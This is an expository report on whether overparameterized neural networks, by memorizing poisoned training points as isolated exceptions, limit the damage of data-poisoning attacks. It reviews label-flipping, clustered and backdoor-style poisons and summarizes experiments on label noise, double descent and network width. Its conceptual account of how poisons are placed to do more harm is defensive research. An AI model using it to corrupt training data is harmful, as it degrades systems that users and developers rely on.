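# Memorization of outliers in overparameterized networks as a buffer against poisoned training points

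## Poisoned training points and models that can fit all of them

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. An attacker may add false examples to make the trained model less accurate. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 100 papers and found it still unclear whether such attacks can significantly subvert deep neural networks in practical settings.

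One proposed reason large networks can tolerate poisoned training points is their spare capacity. A network can memorize each poisoned point as an exception and still classify ordinary inputs much as before. This report calls that protection the buffer. It applies to poisoned points that are scattered and unrelated, and it can fail when the points cluster or share a pattern, or when the model has too little capacity.

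### The classifier and the poisoner

A classifier assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for photographs. It learns from a training set of labeled inputs, and its accuracy is the share of new test inputs it classifies correctly. If each input is a point on a plane, the classifier divides the plane into regions, one or more per class, and the decision boundary is the line where the predicted class changes. The same terms apply to photographs, which have thousands of coordinates instead of two.

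In the notation of *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the attacker adds a set $D_p$ of $m$ poisoned points to the clean training set $D$, and training then minimizes the loss (a penalty for wrong answers) over $D \cup D_p$. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) notes that an attacker can add points to a system that trains on user data just by opening a user account. But Cinà and colleagues doubt that attackers could realistically control a substantial fraction of the data in many applications. The simplest attack, label flipping, changes some of the labels and leaves the inputs unchanged.

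Cinà and colleagues distinguish three kinds of poisoning. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the error on clean test inputs overall, targeted poisoning aims to cause errors on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning plants a trigger that later switches the model's prediction to the attacker's label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) uses the same division. The claim that memorization acts as a buffer concerns indiscriminate poisoning, which is the hardest of the three for an attacker to achieve. A targeted attacker can leave most of the model as it was, whereas an indiscriminate one has to change its predictions over a good part of the data. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) illustrates the difficulty by asking how someone who controls 1% of the training data could raise test error by 10%.

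### Capacity, interpolation and memorization

A model's capacity is roughly the variety of labellings it can learn to reproduce. A classifier that can only draw one straight boundary has little capacity. A model is overparameterized when it has enough capacity to fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. Deep networks can do this even when the labels are random. Interpolation means training a model until it makes no errors on the training set. Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*, define an interpolating classifier $f$ by the condition $f(X_i) = Y_i$ for every training example $i$. This condition does not specify what $f$ does between the training points.

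Label noise means wrong labels in the training set, whether from an attacker or from annotator error, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which models that interpolate noisy labels still do well on new data, contrary to what statisticians long assumed. This is known as benign overfitting, and the paper adds that almost all of the theory for neural networks assumes data with far more dimensions than examples. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) observe in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* that even for linear classifiers, most of the literature treats the case without wrong labels, which is less relevant to poisoning.

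Memorization needs a stricter definition than "fitting", since a model also fits examples that it could have got right without ever seeing them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, a survey, give the definition that Vitaly Feldman introduced. Take an input $x$ with the label $y$ in the training set. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the probability that a model answers $y$ on $x$ after training on the whole set, and $p_{\text{out}}$ the same probability after training on the set without this one example. The memorization score is the difference:

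$$\text{mem}(x, y) = p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}.$$

The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the initial parameters. For an ordinary cat photograph labeled "cat", models trained on it might predict "cat" 99% of the time and models trained without it 98%, for a score of 0.01. If the same photograph is labeled "dog", models trained on it might predict "dog" 99% of the time and models trained without it perhaps 2%, for a score of 0.97. Models fit the wrong label only because that example is in their training set.

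### How the poisons lie

In a simple example, the training points on the left half of a plane are blue and those on the right half are red. An attacker adds 20 points labeled "red" to the left half.

The attacker may scatter the poisoned points widely, so that each has only blue neighbours. These isolated poisons have no pattern in common. A flexible enough classifier can fit each one by drawing a tiny red region around it.

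The attacker may instead cluster all 20 poisons in one small patch. If they outnumber the blue points there, a classifier that follows the local majority will colour the whole patch red and misclassify every clean test input that falls in it. In real data, the patch might be a subpopulation, a group of similar examples such as one kind of cat photograph. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attacks that place poisoned inputs close together for another reason, to fool anomaly detectors.

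In the last arrangement, the 20 points are scattered again, but each has a small ring around it. The ring stands for a feature outside the two coordinates, such as a sticker in the corner of a photograph. These poisoned points share a pattern, as in a backdoor attack. Although they lie far apart on the plane, the single rule "a ring means red" fits them all, and it also applies to any later input with a ring, wherever that input lies.

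The memorization score differs between these arrangements. Removing an isolated poison and retraining turns its spot back to blue, so its score is high. Removing one of 20 clustered poisons leaves 19 that still teach the network the label "red" in that patch, so its score is close to zero. The same holds for one of 20 ringed points. In the strict sense, a network memorizes isolated poisons and *learns* the others, so a low score doesn't show that a poisoned point is harmless.

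### A straight line and one moved point

The case for spare capacity starts from how badly a model without it can fare. Take five points on the line $y = x$: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5). Least squares picks the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points, and its slope is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)(y_i - \bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2} = \frac{10}{10} = 1.$$

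If the last point moves from (5, 5) to (5, −5) and the other four stay where they are, the numerator becomes −10 and the slope becomes −1. The fitted line is then $y = 4 - x$, which slopes downward even though the other four points trend upward.

| x | Clean value | Value after the move | Least-squares line after the move | Points joined by segments, after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
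| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | −5 | −1 | −5 |

The position of the moved point matters as much as how far it moves. *Statistically Significant Linear Regression Coefficients Solely Driven By Outliers In Finite-sample Inference* (Reichel, 2025) gives the change in the fitted coefficients as $(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i^\top \Delta y_i$ when one value $y_i$ changes by $\Delta y_i$. For a single line, the slope changes by $\Delta y_i$ times $(x_i - \bar x)/\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2$. Here that is −10 × 2/10 = −2, which takes the slope from 1 to −1. If the middle point at $x = 3$ had moved by the same amount, the slope would have stayed at 1 and the whole line would have dropped by 2. Statisticians say that a point far from the centre of the $x$ values has high leverage.

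With the other four points fixed, the slope equals one fifth of the last point's height, so an attacker who can set that height freely can produce any slope. The standard measure of this weakness is the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Robust Linear Regression* (Yu, Yao and Bai, 2014) gives it as $1/n$ for least squares on $n$ points, so one bad point is enough, however large the data set.

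It can also be hard to tell from the fitted line which point was moved, because the line misses both the moved point and the unaltered point at $x = 4$ by 4. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) notes that bad leverage points pull the line towards themselves and so often escape notice in an ordinary regression analysis.

Linear classifiers have the same weakness as fitted lines, because a straight boundary cannot bend around one point and can only move as a whole. Cinà and colleagues illustrate this with a street-sign classifier whose straight boundary separates stop signs from speed limits. The poisoned points rotate the boundary until stop signs fall on the wrong side. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) gives an example in which a single added point shifts such a boundary significantly, though a point that extreme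 is also easy to filter out beforehand.

### A curve that bends only where it must

A more flexible model joins neighbouring points with straight segments. Before the move, its curve coincides with $y = x$. After the move, the curve passes through (5, −5) but is unchanged between 1 and 4, so the damage is limited to the stretch between 4 and 5, where the curve now drops. A still more flexible curve could follow $y = x$ up to 4.9 and only then drop, which would limit the damage to a tenth of a unit.

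Wyner and colleagues give much the same account and conclude, contrary to the usual fear of overfitting, that an interpolating fit limits the influence of a noise point on the rest of the data if the fit is local enough. Robust statistical methods handle outliers differently. Least trimmed squares, for example, fits the line only to the points with the smallest errors and leaves the bad point unfitted. The buffer depends on the model fitting the bad point perfectly, with predictions getting worse only in the immediate neighbourhood.

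But passing through every point does not by itself keep the damage local. A polynomial of degree four can also pass through any five points with different $x$ values. On the clean points it is the line $y = x$. After the move it is

$$y = x - 10 \cdot \frac{(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)}{24},$$

which still fits all five points without error. At $x = 0$, on the far side of the data from the moved point, its prediction has gone from 0 to −10.

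The same problem arises in classification. Wyner and colleagues describe a square divided into 20 rows and 20 columns, with 20 training points placed so that each row and each column contains exactly one. The best prediction is "plus" everywhere, but five of the points are labeled "minus". A classifier that gives each of these five points its own small cell is wrong on 5 of the 400 cells, or 1.25% of the square. A classifier that can only divide the square into vertical strips also fits all 20 labels, but it is wrong on the whole column around each mislabeled point, so its error is 25%. Their argument concerns ensembles of decision trees, and it takes experiments to determine whether neural networks behave like the first classifier or the second.

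### The buffer as an argument

Written out, the case for the buffer has four premises.

1. The network has spare capacity: it can fit the regularities in the clean data and every bad label as well.
2. It fits each bad point separately, as an exception, and draws no general rule from several of them.
3. Each such fit changes predictions only for inputs near the bad point.
4. Few test inputs lie near any bad point.

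If all four hold, accuracy on clean inputs barely changes. The resulting model would be what *Grokking* (2022), a paper on networks that learn small algorithmic tasks, calls "a simple function + k exceptions". In that paper the exceptions are a concern, because a function with many of them is far more complicated than the simple one, and a network that has to represent it might not generalize.

A short calculation shows how much the argument depends on the last two premises. Suppose that each of $m$ isolated poisons spoils the predictions on a share $q$ of all test inputs. The added error is then at most $mq$. With 500 poisons in a training set of 50,000 (1%) and a $q$ of one in a million, that is 0.05 percentage points. With a $q$ of one in 10,000, it could reach 5 points. For the added error to reach 10 points, each of the 500 poisons would have to spoil one test input in 5,000, which is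 ten times the share each training point would have if the test inputs were divided equally among them.

Both premises can be tested, and either can fail. Checking whether the trained model reproduces the bad labels tests the first. A model with too little capacity for its data will fail to fit some of them, or will fit them but misfit clean ones. Removing poisons one at a time and then in groups tests the second. If the wrong prediction persists when any single poison is removed and disappears only when the whole group is removed, the network has learned a rule, as it may when poisons are clustered or share a pattern.

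Testing the third premise requires two models, one trained with the poison and one without, and a map of where their predictions differ. It also requires a definition of "near". Cinà and colleagues point out that a tiny change to a deep model's input can greatly change its internal representation. Two photographs that look almost identical may therefore be far apart in the representation that determines the decision boundary, while two that look nothing alike may be close together.

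Whether memorization buffers a network against poisoned training points depends on the attacker as well as the network. Poisoned points in sparse regions of the input space have few test inputs near them. But an attacker who knows where ordinary inputs are dense can put the poisoned points there, and the buffer then holds only if each point spoils predictions in just a very small neighbourhood.

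## How networks fit wrong labels, and how much capacity that takes

Memorization can act as a buffer only if the network can fit every wrong label in its training set and also learn the regularities in the clean data. Experiments since 2016 have shown that ordinary image classifiers can fit the wrong labels. They learn the regularities first, and fitting the wrong labels afterwards usually lowers their accuracy.

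### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers on data whose labels they had replaced with random ones. Most of their tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. They used the same training settings for true and random labels. The results below are for networks trained without regularizers, the standard techniques for discouraging overfitting.

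| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

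Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks that fitted the random labels had learned nothing useful for classifying new photographs. Training on random labels took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Whether a network fits random labels depends on how it is trained as well as its size. When Zhang and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, AlexNet no longer converged on random labels, though Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them.

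The paper also includes a proof that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates each. For CIFAR-10, with photographs cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 2,352. The total is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception has.

The construction first turns each input into a single number $x$, a weighted sum of its coordinates, with the weights chosen so that no two training inputs get the same number. The network then computes

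$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(x - b_j,\, 0).$$

Each hidden unit outputs zero up to its threshold $b_j$ and rises from there. If the training inputs are sorted by $x$, with one threshold just before each, the first unit's weight sets the output at the first input. The second unit is still at zero there, so its weight can set the output at the second input without changing the output at the first, and so on to the last.

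This network fits every label, but it would make a poor buffer. It gives the same output for any two inputs with the same weighted sum, so a wrong label corrupts predictions throughout a thin slab that crosses the entire input space. The vertical strips in the square that Wyner and colleagues describe have the same defect. Training does not necessarily produce this solution.

### What partial corruption costs

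Completely random labels leave nothing to learn, so experiments with partly random labels are more relevant to the buffer. Zhang and colleagues randomized a share of the CIFAR-10 labels, varying it from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, but the wrong labels still did harm. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from pure guessing.

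Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on several networks. They assigned random labels to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the training examples. On average, one random label in ten is correct by chance, so the expected noise rates are 18%, 36%, 54% and 72%. All three networks below fitted at least 99% of their training labels at every noise rate. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits.

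| Test accuracy at a noise rate of | 0% | 18% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 67.4% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| Small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 | 75.0% | 60.5% | 46.2% | 31.0% | 18.3% |
| Fully connected network on MNIST | 97.9% | 87.4% | 73.3% | 54.2% | 32.1% |

The networks can be compared with a rule that gives each test input the label of the most similar training example. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) treats nearest-neighbour rules like this as the model case of memorization. If wrong labels are scattered at random, the rule's accuracy would be roughly its clean accuracy times the share of correct labels. Starting from ResNet-18's clean accuracy of 80.0%, that gives 65.6%, 51.2%, 36.8% and 22.4% as the noise rate rises. ResNet-18's measured accuracies are all within 2.5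 points of these figures. The MNIST network is more accurate than the rule would be at every noise rate, with 87.4% instead of 80.3% at the lowest.

The 9,000 wrong labels lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 12.6 points. In terms of the earlier calculation, each one spoiled about one test input in 71,000, a little less than its equal share of one in 50,000. The loss is bounded and roughly proportional to the noise, a pattern known as tempered overfitting. If the same proportion held at a noise rate of 1%, which Ketha and Ramaswamy did not test, the network would lose about 0.7 points. That damage would be small, but mainly because so few points were poisoned. These networks trained without common regularizers or early stopping, which lowers their accuracy even on clean data.

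### Shared structure first, wrong labels later

Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones and tracked the networks' accuracy on held-out clean data during training. Accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels.

They also measured how many held-out inputs lie close to a decision boundary, by checking whether changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 255, could change the prediction. The share of these inputs rose sharply as the networks went on to fit the wrong labels. This counts against the idea that each wrong label changes predictions only near its own training point, since the held-out inputs were not in the training set.

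In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled photographs. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels it had been given.

The explanation lies in how training updates the parameters. At each step the network moves against the gradient of its loss, and for the usual loss in classification this gradient is

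$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \mathcal{N}_i(\Theta)\,(p_i - y_i).$$

Here $p_i$ is the network's class probabilities for example $i$, and $y_i$ is the label, with a 1 for the labeled class and 0 for the others. The factor $\nabla \mathcal{N}_i(\Theta)$ measures how the network's output on that example changes with each parameter. A wrong label affects this expression only through the difference $p_i - y_i$.

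Suppose a network is trained on 100 cat photographs, 90 labeled "cat" and 10 labeled "dog", and starts by giving "cat" a probability of 0.5 on all of them. The gap between label and prediction is then 0.5 for every photograph. Through the features the photographs share, the 90 correct labels push the probability of "cat" up with a total strength of 45, and the 10 wrong ones push it down with a strength of 5, so the network learns that these features mean "cat". Once the probability reaches 0.9, the two pushes balance (90 × 0.1 = 10 × 0.9 = 9), and the network stops adjusting how it uses the shared features. But each mislabeled photograph still has a gap of 0.9, against 0.1 for a correctly labeled one. The network can close these larger gaps only by using whatever distinguishes each mislabeled photograph from the rest.

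With more classes, the correct labels have a larger early advantage. Wrong labels scattered over nine classes produce inconsistent gradients, which can counteract each other, as Wei and colleagues note. Poisons that all share the same wrong label and the same feature would produce gradients that reinforce each other, and the network could learn them early, like any other pattern.

Liu and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear classifier and two overlapping clouds of points, with the number of coordinates slightly below the number of examples and both growing large. At first the classifier gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabeled examples. Then the gradients from the correctly labeled examples shrink, those from the mislabeled examples dominate, and the classifier memorizes all the wrong labels. Memorizing them takes many coordinates, because the classifier fits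 them along directions unrelated to the true difference between the classes. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites a related result for deep linear networks, which learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and memorize noise late.

Much of the work that followed tries to stop training before the second phase or to prevent that phase. Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls each prediction towards the network's earlier predictions. In their CIFAR-10 test, this prevented memorization and gave high accuracy on both the mislabeled and the clean photographs. Arpit and colleagues had already found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slows the memorization of noise while barely reducing performance on real data.

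These results count against the buffer idea, because the networks do best before they memorize the wrong labels. On MNIST with 80% of labels randomized, the fully connected network that Ketha and Ramaswamy trained scored about 32% at the end of training, but early stopping would have kept it above 90%. Memorization can still act as a buffer in a weaker sense, because if a network is going to fit every label anyway, fitting the wrong ones as exceptions does less harm than changing the general rule to accommodate them.

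### A hundred random labels for each correct one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that networks can still classify well when most of their training labels are random. They kept every correctly labeled example and added α randomly labeled ones for each. With α = 100 on MNIST, only 11 of every 101 labels are correct, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random. A four-layer convolutional network still classified 91% of the test digits correctly, while a perceptron, with no hidden layers, classified about 40% correctly. On CIFAR-10 with α = 10, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet with α = 5, an 18-layer ResNet had the right class among its top five predictions about 70% of the time.

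Networks also tolerated label noise that wasn't uniform. One set of tests on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, skewed the wrong labels towards the classes that networks most often confuse with the true one, towards those they confuse with it least, or towards classes in random order. Accuracy stayed close to the uniform case until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Wrong labels did the most damage on images like those in the test set. When the noisy examples on CIFAR-10 were photographs from a related data set, accuracy fell only half as much as with mislabeled CIFAR-10 photographs, and images of pure static did no noticeable harm.

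This tolerance depends on enough clean data. To reach 90% on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels at α = 10 and about 10,000 at α = 50. Overall, the requirement rose slightly faster than in proportion to α. Accuracy dropped steeply when there was less clean data than this requirement, and adding more helped little once the amount was well above it.

But a network can tolerate wrong labels without memorizing them. In the main experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, it could not have memorized them all, because the same digit image appeared once with its correct label and about 100 times with random ones. A network predicts the same label for identical images, so it could fit only the copies with one particular label and could not reach zero training error.

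Without storing anything about individual images, the network could do no better than predict the overall label frequencies. At α = 100 with ten classes, these are 11/101, or 10.9%, for the correct digit and 10/101, or 9.9%, for each of the others. The difference is only one percentage point, but the network's answer is the digit with the highest probability, so a network that learned these frequencies would classify every digit correctly.

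Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by averaging. Within a training batch, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches gave better accuracy under noise, as this account predicts. To simulate an infinitely large batch, they trained on clean labels with a loss that included the noise's average effect, and accuracy stayed level as α increased. In this limit, noise shrinks the useful part of the gradient without changing its direction.

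In an experiment with 2,500 clean MNIST labels, test accuracy was essentially the same whether the noisy examples reused the cleanly labeled images or used new ones. A network could in principle memorize the wrong labels on new images, but the experiment compared only test accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the network did.

A network can therefore withstand wrong labels in two ways. It can learn the most common label for each kind of input, which works only if that label is correct, or it can store the wrong labels as exceptions, which requires capacity. Robustness to label noise is evidence that memorization acts as a buffer only if the network has fitted the noise. Relying on the most common label gives less assurance against an attacker, who can choose which inputs to mislabel and which labels to give them. Rolnick and colleagues stress that they studied only noise without an adversary.

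### Barely enough capacity, and more than enough

In 2017, Arpit and colleagues suggested that extra capacity lets a network fit noise without interfering with what it learns from real data. On clean MNIST, a network with 4,096 hidden units per layer came close to the best accuracy, but when the data included noise examples, the best accuracy required a larger network. CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern when the noise was in the images. With random labels on CIFAR-10, which is closer to a label-flipping attack, they found no relationship between capacity and accuracy.

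In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues documented a pattern called double descent in the test error of deep networks. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. As a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises to a peak when the model is just large enough to fit all the training data, and then falls again.

The earlier example of a polynomial through five points shows why the peak occurs where it does. A degree-four polynomial has exactly five coefficients, so only one such curve fits the points, and moving one point bent the whole curve. With more coefficients than points, infinitely many curves fit, and some stay close to the clean trend almost everywhere. A network barely able to fit its data is like the degree-four polynomial, because fitting a wrong label changes its predictions across a wide range of inputs.

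Having many solutions helps only if training picks a good one. For linear models, Zhang and colleagues show that the usual training method, started from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. They warn that this explains only part of the models' success on new data. On MNIST, preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution's weights from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

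Gamba and colleagues found that large networks fit wrong labels smoothly rather than with a narrow spike around each one. They altered each training photograph in small steps, for example by shifting it or changing its colours, and measured how fast the loss changed along the way. In small networks that could just fit the data, the loss changed sharply around photographs with clean and wrong labels alike. In large networks it changed gradually around both, and they kept predicting the wrong label over a large volume around each mislabeled photograph.

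So larger networks don't reduce the damage by making the exceptions narrower. These results are still compatible with a buffer, because a network could misclassify every slightly shifted copy of a mislabeled cat photograph and still classify nearly all other cat photographs correctly.

Double descent also appears during training, when the test error falls, rises as the network fits the noise, and falls again. This effect depends on the amount of noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports tests of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% random labels, averaged over ten runs per setting. With less than 2.5% random labels, the effect did not appear at any width, but with 10% it was strong in wide networks. An attacker who controls 1% of the labels would be below the 2.5% level.

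### When more width stops helping

In *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021) trained convolutional networks with widths from 10 to 100,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On clean data, accuracy improved steadily with width. On poisoned data, it rose at first, levelled off and then fell, both when the attack altered the images and when it flipped labels. This fall contradicts what double descent suggests, which is that a larger network is always safer once it is past the peak.

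Their theory concerns networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units and two classes, where each label flips with probability β. It assumes that after a certain transformation a plane can separate the classes with some margin γ. If β is small enough and the network wide enough, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i<n} L(W_i) \;\lesssim\; \frac{\ln^2(\sqrt{n}/4) + \ln(16n/\delta)}{\sqrt{n}\,\gamma^2},$$

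where $L(W_i)$ is the share of new inputs that the network misclassifies after $i$ training steps. The tolerable β shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of flipped labels can grow only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. For 50,000 examples, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 224, or 0.45% of the labels, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues add that β must also be at most of order $1/m$, which for any given flip rate puts a ceiling on the width.

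The bound describes a trend but can't predict a particular network's accuracy. With $n$ = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 15, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The result also averages the error over a single pass through the data, with one example at each step. It doesn't describe a network trained until it has memorized every flipped label, so it isn't direct evidence for or against the buffer.

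Wang and colleagues' theorems guarantee good accuracy for networks of moderate width, but don't prove that very wide ones do worse. So far only experiments have shown that drop in accuracy, and the paper leaves a proof as an open problem. Wang and colleagues also mention a conjecture by other researchers that overparameterization may be necessary for robustness.

The order of learning may be one explanation. Arpit and colleagues found that larger networks need fewer training steps to fit their data, up to a limit. After the same amount of training, a very wide network might have memorized more of the poisons than a narrower one, which would still be in its more accurate early phase. If so, early stopping should remove much of the disadvantage. But width itself could also cause the effect, and an experiment to separate the two explanations would have to compare networks that had fitted the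 same share of the poisons.

Adding examples also uses up capacity. Arpit and colleagues point out that a network of fixed size eventually cannot memorize a growing set of noisy data. This limit matters especially for language models, whose training text can exceed what they can store.

### Where the wrong labels sit in the network

If a network stored wrong labels separately from its general rules, memorizing them might leave those rules intact. Comparing layers is one way to look for such a separation, since each layer turns the previous layer's output into a new representation of the input. According to Ketha and Ramaswamy, *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* places memorization mostly in the later layers.

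Ketha and Ramaswamy tested whether the layers of a network that has memorized wrong labels still contain the information needed to predict the right ones. They used a probe, a simple classifier that takes one layer's output as its input. For each class, the probe finds the directions in which the layer's outputs for that class's training examples vary most. It then assigns a new input to the class whose directions are closest in angle to the layer's output for that input. The probe used the same corrupted labels as the network and left the network's parameters unchanged.

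In almost every case with partly corrupted labels, a probe on at least one layer was more accurate than the network itself. With 80% of labels randomized on MNIST, the probe reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about a third for the network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels randomized, a probe on the best layer reached roughly 62%, compared with 51.5% for the network, but at 20% randomization the probe had no advantage. In several networks, a probe on a late layer also reproduced nearly all the corrupted training labels. The same representation can therefore support both the memorized labels and better predictions on new inputs.

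Part of this improvement may again come from correct labels outvoting wrong ones. The probe summarizes thousands of examples per class, so scattered wrong labels have little influence on it. Other simple probes did about as well, including one that only compares an input with the average of each class.

Ketha and Ramaswamy also ran the probe on untrained networks with random parameters. Except at low levels of corruption, it was still more accurate than the memorized networks. Probes on trained layers usually did better still, but MNIST at 80% corruption was one of the exceptions, so that figure, the most impressive one, is weak evidence that training preserved anything. Probes built with the true labels after training provide stronger evidence. One reached 95% accuracy on the last hidden layer of an MNIST network trained with only random labels, and in every network they tested, at least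 one trained layer did better than the untrained ones.

The useful structure that survives in the layers doesn't help users who rely on the network's own output. To recover it, Ketha and Ramaswamy used the probe to relabel the training data, then retrained the network on the new labels. Accuracy improved clearly for the MNIST networks and some others, but hardly at all for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10. For AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet (100,000 training images) with 20% randomization, relabeling corrected about 6% of the wrong labels but made about 24% of the correct ones wrong, and the retrained network did worse than before.

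## Why one bad point can be fitted without moving the rest of the boundary

In the five-point example, moving one point tilted the whole fitted line. A flat boundary in a space with a million coordinates also moves as a whole, but it can tilt towards features of one training point that no other input shares. This lets it fit a wrong label on that point while its predictions on other inputs stay almost the same.

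### A thousand points in a million dimensions

Suppose there are two classes, +1 and −1, and every input has the form

$$x = y\mu + \xi.$$

$y$ is the true class, and the signal $\mu$ is a fixed vector that points towards the centre of class +1. The noise $\xi$ has $p$ independent coordinates, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. This example uses $n$ = 1,000 training points, $p$ = 1,000,000 coordinates and $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ = 200. An attacker flips the labels of 30 points, a noise rate of 3%, but does not change the inputs.

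A simple stand-in for a trained model is the classifier

$$w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat y_i x_i,$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the label given in the training set. It predicts +1 for an input $x$ if the inner product $w \cdot x$ is positive. The 970 correctly labeled points each add $\mu$ to this sum and the 30 flipped ones each subtract it, so

$$w = 940\,\mu + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat y_i \xi_i.$$

The classifier fits training point $j$ if the score $\hat y_j\, w \cdot x_j$ is positive. For a flipped point, the signal contributes −940 × 200 = −188,000. But $w$ also includes the point's own noise vector, whose inner product with itself is its squared length, about 1,000,000. The score is about −188,000 + 1,000,000 = 812,000, so the classifier reproduces the wrong label.

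The remaining terms are random and much smaller. Two independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product typically around $\sqrt p$ = 1,000 in size, a thousandth of either vector's squared length. The products with the other 999 noise vectors have random signs, so their sum is typically about 31,600 in size. The overlap between the point's noise and 940$\mu$ adds about 13,300. Together they give the score a standard deviation of about 34,000, so 812,000 is nearly 24 standard deviations above zero. All 30 flipped points are fitted, and so are the clean points, which have scores of about 1,188,000.

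Leaving the attacker's point out of the training set removes the million from its score, which drops to about −188,200, or 5.5 standard deviations below zero. The classifier then almost certainly predicts the point's true class, so its memorization score is close to 1.

A new test input has noise that is independent of every training point. Its score for the true class averages 940 × 200 = 188,000, and the standard deviation is the length of $w$:

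$$\lVert w\rVert \approx \sqrt{940^2 \times 200 + 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000} \approx 34{,}300.$$

The average test input is thus 5.5 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary. With no flipped labels, the figures would be 200,000 and 34,600, which puts it 5.8 standard deviations away. The flipped labels raise the expected test error from about 4 in a billion to about 21 in a billion, a fivefold increase that no realistic test set could detect.

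The flips do move the boundary, turning $w$ by about 18 degrees. But nearly all of this turn is along the noise vectors of the 30 flipped points, and a new input's noise is nearly orthogonal to those too. No test input lies near a flipped point either, since two inputs of the same class are typically about $\sqrt{2p}$ ≈ 1,414 apart, one hundred times the length of $\mu$.

### The same points with 100,000 coordinates

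With $p$ = 100,000 and everything else unchanged, a flipped point's own noise contributes only about 100,000 to its score. The score then averages −188,000 + 100,000 = −88,000, with a standard deviation of about 16,600. This is 5.3 standard deviations below zero, so the classifier predicts the true class instead of fitting the wrong label. The average score becomes positive, favoring the wrong label, when $p$ exceeds 188,000.

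Test inputs still have a wide margin in this case, 11.3 standard deviations compared with 11.5 without flips. This is because the 970 correct labels outweigh the 30 wrong ones, as correct labels did in the experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, and not because of memorization.

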